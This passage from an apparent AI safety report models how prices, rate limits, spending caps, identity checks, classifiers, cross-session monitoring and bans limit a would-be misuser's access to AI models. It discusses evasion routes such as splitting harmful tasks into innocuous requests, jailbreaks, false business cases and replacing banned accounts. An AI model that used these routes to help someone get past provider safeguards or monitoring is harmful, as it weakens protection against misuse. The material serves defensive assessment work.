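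| Time | 14 days | 6 months | 2 years |
| Skill in the field | Little or none | Good, mainly in cybercrime | Expert |
| Skill with AI models | Can run existing software | Can adapt agents and models | Can build its own systems |
| Willingness to break the law | Yes, but inexperienced | Routine | Routine abroad, with official protection at home |
| Other people's accounts and machines | None at the start | Buys and steals them | Steals them, and can use front companies |

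The budgets are deliberately far apart because small differences, such as whether a gang has $1 million or $1.5 million, rarely change a conclusion. The group's $1 million is the maximum for a whole campaign, and a gang that attacks many small victims would spend far less on each. For new biological weapons, the team Anthropic describes, with millions of dollars and trained scientists, is a better model than a cybercrime gang. That team falls between the second and third columns.

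Money is least useful for describing the state programme, because a state can buy or build its own hardware and may try to steal a model's weights. If it succeeds in stealing them, the developer's prices no longer matter. The $100 million figure is mainly useful for checking whether an obstacle would stop an actor who can buy almost anything on sale.

### The running case

The running case is the lone novice, with these assumptions:

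- **Money.** The novice has $30,000 and can spend all of it on getting and using AI models, including any accounts or hardware.
- **Time.** The 14 days begin when the novice first tries to get access, so waiting for a provider's approval uses some of them. Software can run day and night, which gives 336 hours.
- **Skill.** The novice has no training in the field of the harm, but can follow instructions and run existing agent software. The novice can use methods that others have published for getting around safeguards, but can't invent new ones.
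- **Law and access.** The novice starts with one genuine identity and no stolen accounts, and is willing to lie to a provider or buy access from a criminal. The cost comes out of the $30,000.

The assumption about money is generous, since a real misuser with $30,000 in total would have other expenses. The assumed 14 days is short, though, since Anthropic expects non-experts seeking biological weapons to need weeks or months, and the novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had eight weeks. A user held back by a daily limit could obtain four times as many tokens in eight weeks as in 14 days, but a user who had already run out of money would gain nothing from the extra time. The effect of changing the time in this case therefore depends on which limit applies first.

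$30,000 spread evenly over 14 days is about $2,140 a day, or $89 an hour. AISI's cyber runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, so the novice could pay for about 3,000 of them, or roughly nine an hour for the whole fortnight. A provider might not let a new customer use the model that heavily, even if the customer can afford it.

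## What prices, rate limits and spending caps allow one account

A paying customer of a hosted model has to stop when the money runs out, when the time runs out at the fastest rate the provider allows, or when the account reaches a spending cap. The most tokens the customer can use is the smallest of the three totals:

*T* = min(*M* / *p*, *r* × *t*, *C* / *p*)

Here *M* is the customer's money, *p* is the average price per token, *r* is the rate limit in tokens per minute, *t* is the time in minutes, and *C* is the most the provider will let the account spend in that time. The formula applies to an undisturbed account, meaning one the provider does not ban and whose requests it does not refuse.

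In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) use a similar budget for attackers who copy a model by training another one on its answers. In their account, the number of queries an attacker can make depends on the attacker's funds, the cost of inference, the provider's limits and the attacker's skill at getting around those limits. They found that the same defence could look effective or ineffective depending on the attacker they assumed, and argue that researchers should state that assumption.

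### The average price of an agent's tokens

The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens for new input, cached input and output. The prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and OpenAI's token rates for ChatGPT.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |

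The average price depends on the mix. If *s* is each category's share of all tokens, then

*p* = *s*(cached) × *p*(cached) + *s*(new) × *p*(new) + *s*(output) × *p*(output).

Take the agent from the first section, which works for 100 steps and adds 2,000 tokens to its history at each one. Suppose the model writes 500 of those tokens and the other 1,500 are the results of its actions. With Claude Fable 5.2, the run costs:

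| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 9.9 million | $0.20 | $1.98 |
| New input | 200,000 | $8.00 | $1.60 |
| Output | 50,000 | $40.00 | $2.00 |
| All tokens | 10.15 million | $0.55 on average | $5.58 |

The average price of 55 cents per million tokens is about a seventieth of the listed output price of $40, because output makes up only half a per cent of the tokens. At that average, a misuser with $30,000 could afford about 55 billion tokens for this agent. An assessor who used the output price instead would estimate only 750 million.

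The same run costs $14.90 with GPT-6 Astra, or $1.47 per million tokens. That includes OpenAI's charge of $12.50 per million for adding new text to the cache, while the Fable figure leaves out any such charge. Without the cache, the Fable run would cost about $83, or $8.16 per million, so the agent's design affects the cost even more than the choice between these models. Cache discounts also change, so an assessor should look up the price of the model in question. Fable 5.2's cached input, for example, costs a fortieth as much as its new input, rather than the usual tenth.

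Length and speed also affect the price. OpenAI doubles Astra's input and cache prices and raises its output price by 50% for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens. The agent above would exceed that threshold at its 137th step unless it shortened its history.

Anthropic and OpenAI both charge half price for requests that customers submit in a batch for later processing, and OpenAI offers the same discount on Flex, its slower service. Batches work well for someone with thousands of separate questions, such as whether each file in a large program contains a flaw, but poorly for an agent, which needs each answer before it can take the next step. If every answer took two hours, an agent could take only 168 steps in 14 days.

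### What rate limits count

Providers mainly limit API customers' requests per minute and tokens per minute, and some add daily limits. The provider rejects any request over the limit, and the customer's software waits and tries again. Providers may enforce a limit over a shorter period than the stated one. For example, Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second.

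Providers count tokens differently. Anthropic has separate limits for input and output, and cached input does not count towards either. The true ceiling on an agent's total tokens is therefore much higher than the published number. It is

*r* = min(*I* / *s*(new), *O* / *s*(output), *q* × *a*),

where *I* and *O* are the limits on new input and output tokens per minute, *q* is the limit on requests per minute and *a* is the average number of tokens per request.

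On 25 November 2026, Anthropic's lowest standard tier allowed 500,000 new input tokens, 100,000 output tokens and 4,000 requests a minute for its Fable 5 models. For the agent in the example, the output limit is the tightest. It would let the account use about 20 million total tokens a minute, or about 409 billion in 14 days. The input limit would permit about 25 million a minute, and the request limit far more. A single agent could not write 100,000 tokens a minute, but a customer can run many agents at once on the same account.

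According to Respan, a software vendor, a new organisation can use 1 million tokens a minute on OpenAI's flagship models. OpenAI estimates the size of a request from its length, so an agent's cached history presumably counts towards this limit. The example agent averages about 100,000 tokens per request, so it could send only about ten requests a minute.

OpenAI also limits how quickly a customer's traffic can grow. Once traffic reaches 1 million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises increasing it by no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes, and it may reject requests from customers who go faster, even if they are within their other limits. Growing from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute at that pace takes ten increases, or about two and a half hours. This protects OpenAI's servers from surges, but for someone with two weeks, the delay would take up less than 1 per cent of the time.

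Google also limits how fast an account can spend. As of July 2026, an account on its first paid tier could spend $10 in any ten minutes, and an account on either of the next two tiers could spend $200. Whether the limit applies depends on the customer's billing history.

### Usage tiers and spending caps

Rate limits usually rise as a customer builds a payment history. OpenAI automatically raises an organisation's limits once the total credit it has bought reaches a threshold. According to Respan, an organisation that has bought $500 of credit can use up to 40 million tokens a minute. Because the threshold is based on credit bought, not credit used, a customer with enough money could reach it on the first day. OpenAI also approves a separate monthly usage limit for each organisation, so a new customer with the higher rate limit still cannot spend an unlimited amount.

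Google makes customers wait. Google's *Billing* gave these conditions in August 2026:

| Google tier | What the account needs | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | A working billing account | $250 |
| Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | $2,000 |
| Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

Spending on any Google Cloud service counts towards these thresholds, so an established customer of Google's other services may qualify for a high tier before sending its first request to a model. Moving from Tier 1 to Tier 2 also raises the number of tokens a customer can have queued in batch jobs for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 5 million to 500 million.

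As of 25 November, Anthropic's standard tiers had monthly caps of $500 (Start), $1,000 (Build) and $200,000 (Scale). New customers may begin on an Evaluation tier with lower limits, which rise automatically as they use the service. Anthropic bases promotion on a customer's usage history and standing, with no fixed payment or waiting period, and customers can also ask for a higher tier. Above Scale, large customers negotiate their own terms and have no standard monthly cap.

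Anthropic's and Google's caps apply to calendar months, so an account that reaches its cap can resume on the first of the next month. A misuser who starts two weeks of work a week before a month ends can therefore spend the cap twice. In the formula, *C* is the monthly cap multiplied by the number of calendar months in which the work takes place. If the limits rise partway through, the assessor should calculate each stage separately and add the results.

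### Subscriptions

A subscription has a fixed price and an allowance that refills at intervals. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month. Each includes an allowance for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Work, which handles other long tasks. OpenAI sets a separate weekly limit on messages to its GPT-6 Pro model. For a subscription, the first two terms of the formula give way to

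*T* = *A* × *w*,

where *A* is the allowance in tokens and *w* is the number of times the customer receives it. Two weeks of work would use two weekly allowances, or three if the allowance refills on a fixed day and the customer starts in the middle of a week.

*A* is hard to determine. OpenAI says that how much work a subscriber can complete depends on the model, the task and the settings, so an assessor cannot tell from a plan's price how many tokens it includes. The assessor can measure this by running the agent in question on the plan until the allowance runs out. Subscriptions may give a misuser more tokens per dollar than the API does, but money left over after paying the fee does not increase the allowance.

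*ChatGPT-Gerätelimits* (November 2026), an article by the German IT firm ctsd, reported that OpenAI had limited the number of paid ChatGPT subscriptions per device and per payment card. Signing out of one account does not free a slot for another, and OpenAI has not published the limits. The rule targets customers who run several cheap subscriptions at once, so it does not change a single account's allowance.

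People who need only a few dozen answers may not have to pay. OpenAI made text chats unlimited for free users in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026).

### The running case

At AISI's average of $10 for a run of 50 million tokens, the novice's $30,000 buys 3,000 runs, or 150 billion tokens. If the provider allows the account 1 million tokens a minute, counting everything the model reads and writes, the account can use at most about 20 billion tokens in the 20,160 minutes of the fourteen days. The novice would run out of time after about 400 runs, with nearly $26,000 unspent.

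This result depends on the price. The rate limit stops the novice first only if

*p* < *M* / (*r* × *t*),

which here is $1.49 per million tokens. AISI's average works out at $0.20 per million, well below that, but it is probably too low for the best models now on sale. Some of AISI's runs may have ended before they reached the limit, and $0.20 is what Fable 5.2 charges for cached input alone. At the 55 cents in the example above, the money would buy about 55 billion tokens and the rate limit would still come first. At GPT-6 Astra's $1.47, the novice would run out of money and time almost together. An agent that could not use the cache at Fable's prices would exhaust the money after 3.7 billion tokens.

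The answer also depends on the account's tier. The table keeps the price at $0.20 per million tokens and assumes that the 14 days fall within one calendar month.

| Account | What stops the novice | Spending | Tokens | 50-million-token runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Tier 1 | Spending cap | $250 | 1.25 billion | 25 |
| Anthropic Start | Spending cap | $500 | 2.5 billion | 50 |
| Anthropic Build | Spending cap | $1,000 | 5 billion | 100 |
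| Google Tier 2 | Spending cap | $2,000 | 10 billion | 200 |
| OpenAI, new account | Rate limit | $4,000 | 20 billion | 400 |
| OpenAI, after $500 of credit | Money | $30,000 | 150 billion | 3,000 |
| Anthropic Scale | Money | $30,000 | 150 billion | 3,000 |

The OpenAI rows apply only if the organisation's approved monthly limit is high enough, which an assessor would have to confirm. If it is, the assumed rate of 1 million tokens a minute applies to a new OpenAI account only until the novice buys $500 of credit. After that, the account could use up to 806 billion tokens in 14 days, but the novice would run out of money first.

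For new accounts at Anthropic and Google, the monthly cap restricts spending much more than the rate limit does. A Google customer on Tier 1 could reach the $250 cap in a little over four hours while staying within the limit of $10 every ten minutes. The novice could move up to Tier 2 after three days but could not reach Tier 3, which takes 30 days. Working across the end of a month would raise the total to at most $4,000 at Google and $1,000 on Anthropic's Start tier.

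A novice with a new Anthropic account fits the Start row or a lower one, unless Anthropic moves the account to a higher tier during the 14 days. For a cautious figure, an assessor should use the highest tier the misuser could plausibly reach in that time, including by asking for it. The novice is willing to lie to a provider, so the assessor also has to judge whether a request backed by a false business case would succeed.

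Whether these differences matter depends on how often a run succeeds. If each run has a 5 per cent chance and the runs are independent, the 25 runs allowed by Google's Tier 1 cap of $250 give a 72 per cent chance of at least one success, so the cap offers little protection. If each run has a 0.1 per cent chance, 25 runs give about a 2.5 per cent chance and 3,000 runs give 95 per cent, so the cap would usually prevent a success.

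Caps restrain the other two actors from the previous section less, because both have time to build a payment record. A criminal group with $1 million and six months could spend all the money through one account on Anthropic's Scale tier, where the cap would allow $1.2 million over that period. A state programme spending $100 million over two years would need about $4.2 million a month, more than any standard tier allows. It could use a front company to negotiate its own terms with Anthropic, or to buy capacity beyond the usual rate limits through OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers*. Either route involves talking to the provider's sales staff, so the obstacle would be their scrutiny of the company rather than a token limit.

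### Whether the limits will last

Providers set these limits mainly to share scarce computing power and avoid unpaid bills. All three companies also mention abuse, but they use the word for different things. OpenAI's example is someone who floods the API with requests to disrupt the service, regardless of what the answers contain. Its other two reasons are fair access and managing server load. Anthropic's reasons are closest to the concern of this report, because it lists mitigating misuse alongside managing capacity and says its low starting limits are meant to prevent fraud and abuse.

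Google says its spending caps protect customers from unexpected charges and keep the service available. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* links their introduction to developers' billing problems. Caps also limit how much a provider can lose when customers pay after using the service, as some of Google's do. New Google customers generally pay in advance, up to $5,000 at a time, which removes most of that risk. Google could therefore raise the caps on those accounts without extending much more credit.

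The budget for a single account can grow quickly. In September 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates* (Willison, 2025) recorded that OpenAI had raised the limit for GPT-5 on its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute. Over 14 days, the higher limit allows 10 billion tokens instead of 0.6 billion, or about 200 of the novice's runs instead of 12. Respan reports a limit of 1 million tokens a minute for new accounts, twice the limit Willison recorded.

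Anthropic has also raised its caps. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of its main models, the highest standard tier had a cap of $5,000 a month. Customers could not reach that tier until 14 days after their first purchase, so the novice would have reached it as the time ran out. The highest standard cap is now 40 times as large.

Limits can also tighten when demand exceeds supply. In September, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* that OpenAI had stopped selling new $200 subscriptions while it added capacity, even though it had expanded its computing power 9.5-fold since 2023. Later that month, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’* that OpenAI would halve the usage included in the $200 plan from 30 October. McNeal (2026) reported in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* that on that day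 OpenAI instead doubled the limits on its Pro plans after customers complained. OpenAI is also selling the $200 plan again. None of these changes had a stated connection with misuse. An evaluator who used the announced cut to set a misuser's budget in mid-October would have had the wrong figure by the end of the month.

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing inference and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial use, but that their robustness against adversaries varies substantially. A provider with rate limits set for business reasons has the technical means to restrict misusers, but it may not have set the limits low enough to do so or promised to keep them.

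An assessor who relies on a limit should therefore ask whether the provider would keep that limit even with spare capacity, and whether any safety policy commits the provider to do so. Without such a commitment, the assessor should repeat the calculation with the rate limit and the cap removed, leaving only *M* / *p*. In the running case, this raises the total for an account on Anthropic's Start tier from 2.5 billion to 150 billion tokens. If the model would be acceptably safe even at the higher total, later changes to the limits do not affect the conclusion. If it would be acceptably safe only at the lower total, the assessment is valid only while the cap stays in place, and the provider should reassess the model before raising the cap.

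## How identity checks, detection and bans reduce usable access

An account with a high spending cap is of little use to a misuser if the provider closes it on the first day. Providers also block individual answers, so some of a misuser's requests produce nothing. After working out what one undisturbed account allows, an assessor therefore has to estimate *V*, the number of usable tokens an account yields before the provider closes it. Usable tokens are those spent on requests that the model actually helps with. The assessor also needs to know how much money and time it takes to replace a closed account. Classifiers and monitoring mainly affect *V*, while identity checks mainly affect how much money and time a replacement takes.

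### Who has to prove their identity

Anthropic and OpenAI ask only some of their customers for identity documents. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask when a user tries to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. The user must show a physical, government-issued photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside company, runs the check, which usually takes less than five minutes. It rejects photocopies, digital IDs and student cards. When Anthropic changed its privacy policy in summer 2026 to cover these requests, a spokesperson said they would affect only a small subset of users, whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned (SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026)).

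OpenAI may require verification before it opens certain products, features or models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes one check for individuals, which resembles Anthropic's, and another for businesses. A business gives its legal name, address and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with registration or tax records. Customers who fail can go on using whatever they could use before, so this check protects particular models and features and leaves the basic account open. OpenAI also occasionally asks ordinary users for a government ID and makes no exceptions, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

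The novice in the running case has one genuine identity and would probably pass any of these checks, because a passport doesn't show what someone plans to do. The checks matter more after a ban, because OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation and warns that further attempts may lead it to block access. A novice who loses a verified account therefore can't replace it honestly. Verification also gives the police a name, which may deter a cautious person from starting. Where a provider asks for no documents, neither obstacle exists and a new account is much easier to get.

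### Vetted access to stronger models

For its most capable cybersecurity models, OpenAI also asks what customers intend to do. Its programme began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks, and later gained further tiers for people willing to prove that they defend computer systems (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). OpenAI now calls it Daybreak and offers these levels of access:

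| Access | Who can have it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing: general models with the usual safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on the strongest general models |
| Daybreak Red with a further approval | Organisations that OpenAI has approved for this model | GPT-6 Cyber |

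An individual who applies for Blue must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval, nor does a purchase or contract. OpenAI also weighs the applicant's intended use and ability to help defenders. It forbids approved customers from reselling their access or building it into products for others.

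GPT-6 Cyber came out on 5 November 2026. It finds software flaws that an attacker could exploit and confirms that they are real, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a small number of approved customers can use it at first, because of concerns that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful in the wrong hands. Individuals can't apply for Red, so the novice can't spend anything on GPT-6 Cyber, whatever the price per token, without getting hold of an approved organisation's access.

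The novice could apply for Blue with a genuine passport and a false account of defensive work. If OpenAI approved the application, the novice's tokens would cost the same, but the model would refuse less, so more of the tokens would be usable. An assessor should therefore estimate *V* separately for each level of access and judge how likely the misuser is to reach each one. Any wait for approval would use up part of the 14 days.

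A misuser's budget for a restricted model may not stay at zero. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 only to partners approved by the US government. The company called this temporary and expected wider release within weeks. By November, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol with standard access. If an assessment relies on vetting, assessors should repeat it before the developer opens the model to everyone.

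### Classifiers that block requests

A classifier, in this context, is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic trained the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to sort requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as building ransomware or sabotaging a power grid. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as writing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it. Security professionals do this every day, but Anthropic expects to block it until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
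- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning public systems, or finding flaws that other available models can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests and block a large fraction.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging or installing security patches. Any blocks here are likely to be mistakes.

Anthropic allows only requests that look clearly safe, so it deliberately blocks some in the low-risk category as a precaution. It calls these blocked requests the safety margin. A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also turns away more legitimate customers. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

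If the classifiers block everything a misuser needs, *V* is zero and money makes no difference, as with Fable 5 in the *Beyond Success Rate* tests. If they block only some requests, the misuser gets fewer usable tokens for the same money. When a share *s* of the tokens paid for is usable, each usable token costs *p* / *s*, so a misuser who wastes half the tokens pays double for each usable one. Blocking a single question wastes very little because the model writes no answer, but blocking an agent at its 80th step can waste much more because the misuser has already paid for the first 79.

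Some misusers will know a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic has proposed rating each jailbreak from 0 to 4 according to how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. An assessor estimating *V* can use the same criteria. A jailbreak that works on one software flaw yields few usable tokens, while one that works on most tasks could provide enough for a whole campaign. The novice can use only published methods, so a jailbreak that takes specialists months to find is irrelevant until someone publishes it.

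### Monitoring across sessions

A classifier that checks each request separately can miss a harmful project made up of requests that look harmless. The person who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had consulted ChatGPT without directly asking how to build a bomb. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites this case and aims to measure how much help people can get by splitting a task into harmless-looking requests, and how easily a provider could notice.

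The test questions had to be ones that a safe model would refuse and a weak model could not answer. GPT-4.1 generated 4,800 candidates by rewriting questions from an existing test of hazardous knowledge. The first filter kept the 4,042 on which several strong models without strict safeguards agreed about the answer. The second kept the 1,227 of those that Claude models refused, and the third kept those that weak models usually got wrong. This left 50 multiple-choice questions in biology, along with some in cybersecurity. For each biology question, an attacker could send the strong model at most 12 requests.

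The table shows the percentage of the biology questions attackers answered correctly by asking directly, by using the most successful of four jailbreaks, and by using the researchers' improved method of splitting up the task.

| Model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Split requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
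| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |

Splitting the task helped most with GPT-5, which almost always refused the original questions but answered 48.3 per cent of the smaller ones. Splitting had no advantage over jailbreaks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions directly. The results come from only 50 questions, the models are no longer current, and guessing on a multiple-choice test yields some correct answers. Even so, an attacker who needs 12 requests per question will not come near a token limit, so the provider has to rely on noticing the pattern of requests.

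Brown and colleagues measured detection with AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Llama Guard, a published safety classifier, scored 0.71 on individual jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on individual split requests. After the researchers trained it on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

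They then tested a monitor that follows each user across sessions. It keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, and a language model reads them together and decides whether to block the user. This raised the AUC on split requests from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general model. The larger model gained more, probably because it reasons better about many requests at once. However, attackers who adapted to the monitor could still greatly increase false alarms with every classifier tested.

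The monitor works only if the provider can connect all of a person's requests to one stable identity. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could move between accounts. They argue that this takes effort, because each new account may need a new means of payment or proof of identity, and that the switching itself may look unusual to the provider. They also cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which the attackers split their work into plausible requests. Anthropic disrupted the campaign partly by banning the accounts involved. Brown and colleagues conclude that providers may want to make disposable identities harder to obtain, so that monitoring each user becomes more useful.

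### Measuring how much safeguards slow a misuser

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to combine all these obstacles into one estimate. They measure the obstacles in time, because a novice who has to spend weeks getting past safeguards may give up. Testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, as the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains, so the developer tests some of them separately and combines the results:

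1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. A red team tries to get the protected model to fulfil them. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading safeguards.
3. The developer does not close red-team accounts during this main evaluation, because constant bans would leave the team less time to look for weaknesses and make the results erratic. It tells members when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their time.
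4. A separate red team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try.
5. The developer combines the curves and extrapolates them beyond the period tested.

The next step converts the extra time into a chance of success. Let *Q* be the number of harmful requests a novice would make per day if the model had no safeguards, and *E*(*r*) the total time spent evading safeguards to get *r* requests fulfilled. Without safeguards, *r* requests take *r* / *Q* days. With them, the novice reaches the same point later, so

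*p*(post)[*r* / *Q* + *E*(*r*)] = *p*(pre)[*r* / *Q*],

where *p*(pre) and *p*(post) are the chances of success after a given time, without and with safeguards.

Suppose an attempt needs 100 requests and a novice would make five a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. In the main evaluation, the red team spends 10 days finding ways to get the 100 requests fulfilled and would have lost 10 accounts to bans. If the separate evaluation shows that each ban adds three days, *E*(100) is 40 days and the whole attempt takes 60. Bans account for 30 of the 40 extra days, so an error in the ban evaluation would matter more here than an error in the main one.

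The effect on risk depends on how many people persist for that long. Clymer and colleagues multiply the average chance of success by *a*, the number of attempts per year, and *D*, the expected damage from each success:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *w*(*t*) d*t*

Here *w*(*t*) is again the distribution of how long novices are willing to spend. The developer calculates *R* for the protected model and subtracts the risk that would exist if nobody had the model. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, and completing the 100 requests takes 20 days without safeguards and 60 days with them. If 30 per cent of novices would persist for 20 days, 5 per cent would persist for 60, and 10 per cent of those who complete the requests succeed, the expected number of successes is 0.3 a year without safeguards and 0.05 with them. If 0.02 a year would happen without the model, the safeguards reduce the model's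 contribution from 0.28 to 0.03 a year.

These results depend on the red team being at least as capable as real misusers. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people who have a record of defeating safeguards and own no shares in the company, and paying them bonuses for success. Team members should have at least the resources of a novice, including a cash budget, which would be $30,000 in the running case. The hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when their price falls below what a novice might pay.

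The method assumes that a novice makes a fixed number of requests per day and would gain nothing from making more. That is reasonable for someone asking for advice on laboratory work, but not for someone running an agent whose success rate rises with its token budget. In the second case, an assessor needs to know how bans affect the number of tokens the agent can use.

### The price of replacing accounts

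Suppose a misuser wants *N* usable tokens, and each account yields *V* of them before the provider closes it. The misuser needs about *N* / *V* accounts. If each account costs *c* to obtain, and tokens cost *p* each, the total bill is

*N* × *p* + (*N* / *V*) × *c* = *N* × (*p* + *c* / *V*).

The effective price per token is therefore *p* + *c* / *V*. Replacement also takes time. If the misuser uses one account at a time and needs a delay *d* to replace it, the number of accounts available in time *t* is about *t* / *d*. The total number of usable tokens is the smaller of what the money and the time allow:

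*T* = min[*M* / (*p* + *c* / *V*), *V* × *t* / *d*]

This leaves out the time it takes to use up each account, which is usually short compared with *d*. If it isn't, the assessor should replace *d* with *d* + *V* / *r*, where *r* is the rate limit. The assessor should also replace *p* with *p* / *s* if blocked requests waste many tokens.

For the running case, assume, purely for illustration, that an account yields 5 million usable tokens, a new one costs $50, and replacing it takes one day. The $50 adds $10 per million tokens, which raises the price from $0.20 to $10.20. At that price, $30,000 would buy about 2.9 billion tokens. But the novice can use only 14 accounts in 14 days, which yield 70 million tokens and cost about $714 in total, so most of the $30,000 goes unspent.

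Without bans, a rate limit of 1 million tokens a minute would let the novice use about 20 billion tokens in the 14 days, enough for about 400 runs of 50 million tokens each. With bans, on these assumptions, the novice would have enough tokens for one such run and part of another. No single account would last for a whole run, so an agent would also have to continue its work from one account to the next. The novice's total with bans would still exceed the 30 million tokens that models needed to complete AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. Bans would mainly limit how many times the novice could try. If each full run succeeds 5 per cent of the time, the novice would be almost certain to succeed with 400 runs but would have a 5 per cent chance with one.

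The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rate limit of 1 million tokens a minute.

| Change | Effective price per million tokens | What stops the novice | Usable tokens in 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10.20 | Replacement delay | 70 million |
| Each account yields 50 million tokens | $1.20 | Replacement delay | 700 million |
| Replacement takes one hour | $10.20 | Replacement delay | About 1.6 billion |
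| A new account costs $2,400 | $480.20 | Money | 60 million |
| The novice can't replace the first account | – | The first ban | 5 million |

In this case, the delay limits the novice much more than the price does. With one replacement a day, the novice would run out of money before running out of time only if each new account cost more than about $2,140. A provider that wants to restrict someone with $30,000 and two weeks would therefore achieve more by slowing down replacement than by making it moderately more expensive. This holds only for a misuser with one account at a time, because someone who pools many accounts can prepare replacements in advance and avoid most of the delay.

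### Estimating how long an account lasts

Bans usually respond to what a person asks, so it is easier to estimate the number of requests before a ban and then convert it into tokens. If each request has a chance *q* of getting the account closed, the account lasts for about 1 / *q* requests on average. With *k* usable tokens per request,

*V* ≈ *k* / *q*.

If *q* is 2 per cent, an account lasts about 50 requests. The agent in the previous section averages about 100,000 tokens per request, so it would get 5 million tokens from an account, as assumed above. Under the same monitoring, a person whose questions and answers average 2,000 tokens would get only 100,000. That person needs far fewer tokens than the agent, but might well lose the account before getting them. The chance of asking 60 questions without a ban is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 per cent. Monitoring can therefore restrict a person asking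 questions even where prices and rate limits do not.

The formula treats each request as an independent risk. If a monitor uses a user's whole history, the chance of a ban should rise with each harmful request as evidence accumulates.

Delays in review can increase *V* considerably. If an automated system flags an account immediately but a person takes a day to confirm the ban, an agent using 1 million tokens a minute could use 1.44 billion tokens in the meantime, for about $288. Providers can prevent this by suspending the account until someone reviews it. A low rate limit also helps by restricting what an account can use before the review, even if the limit alone would never stop the misuser.

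A provider could estimate *V* from the accounts it has already banned for similar misuse. This estimate would be too low because it leaves out the misusers the provider never caught, whose accounts lasted longest. A better method, which also covers accounts that escape detection, is to give a red team ordinary accounts without telling enforcement staff about the test, and record how many usable tokens each account yields.

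### Missed misusers, wrongful bans and fast harms

If the provider never detects a misuser, only prices, rate limits and spending caps limit the misuser's budget. Suppose monitoring catches half of all novices, limiting them to 70 million tokens each, and misses the other half, who can each use about 20 billion at the same rate limit. The average of about 10 billion describes neither group, so an assessor should report the two budgets separately and estimate how many misusers fall into each group.

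Providers could catch more misusers by banning users on weaker suspicion, but they would also ban more innocent people. Suppose a service has a million users, 10 of whom are misusers, and its monitor flags 80 per cent of misusers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag eight misusers and about 1,000 innocent users. Human reviewers can clear some of the innocent users, but they take time and make mistakes.

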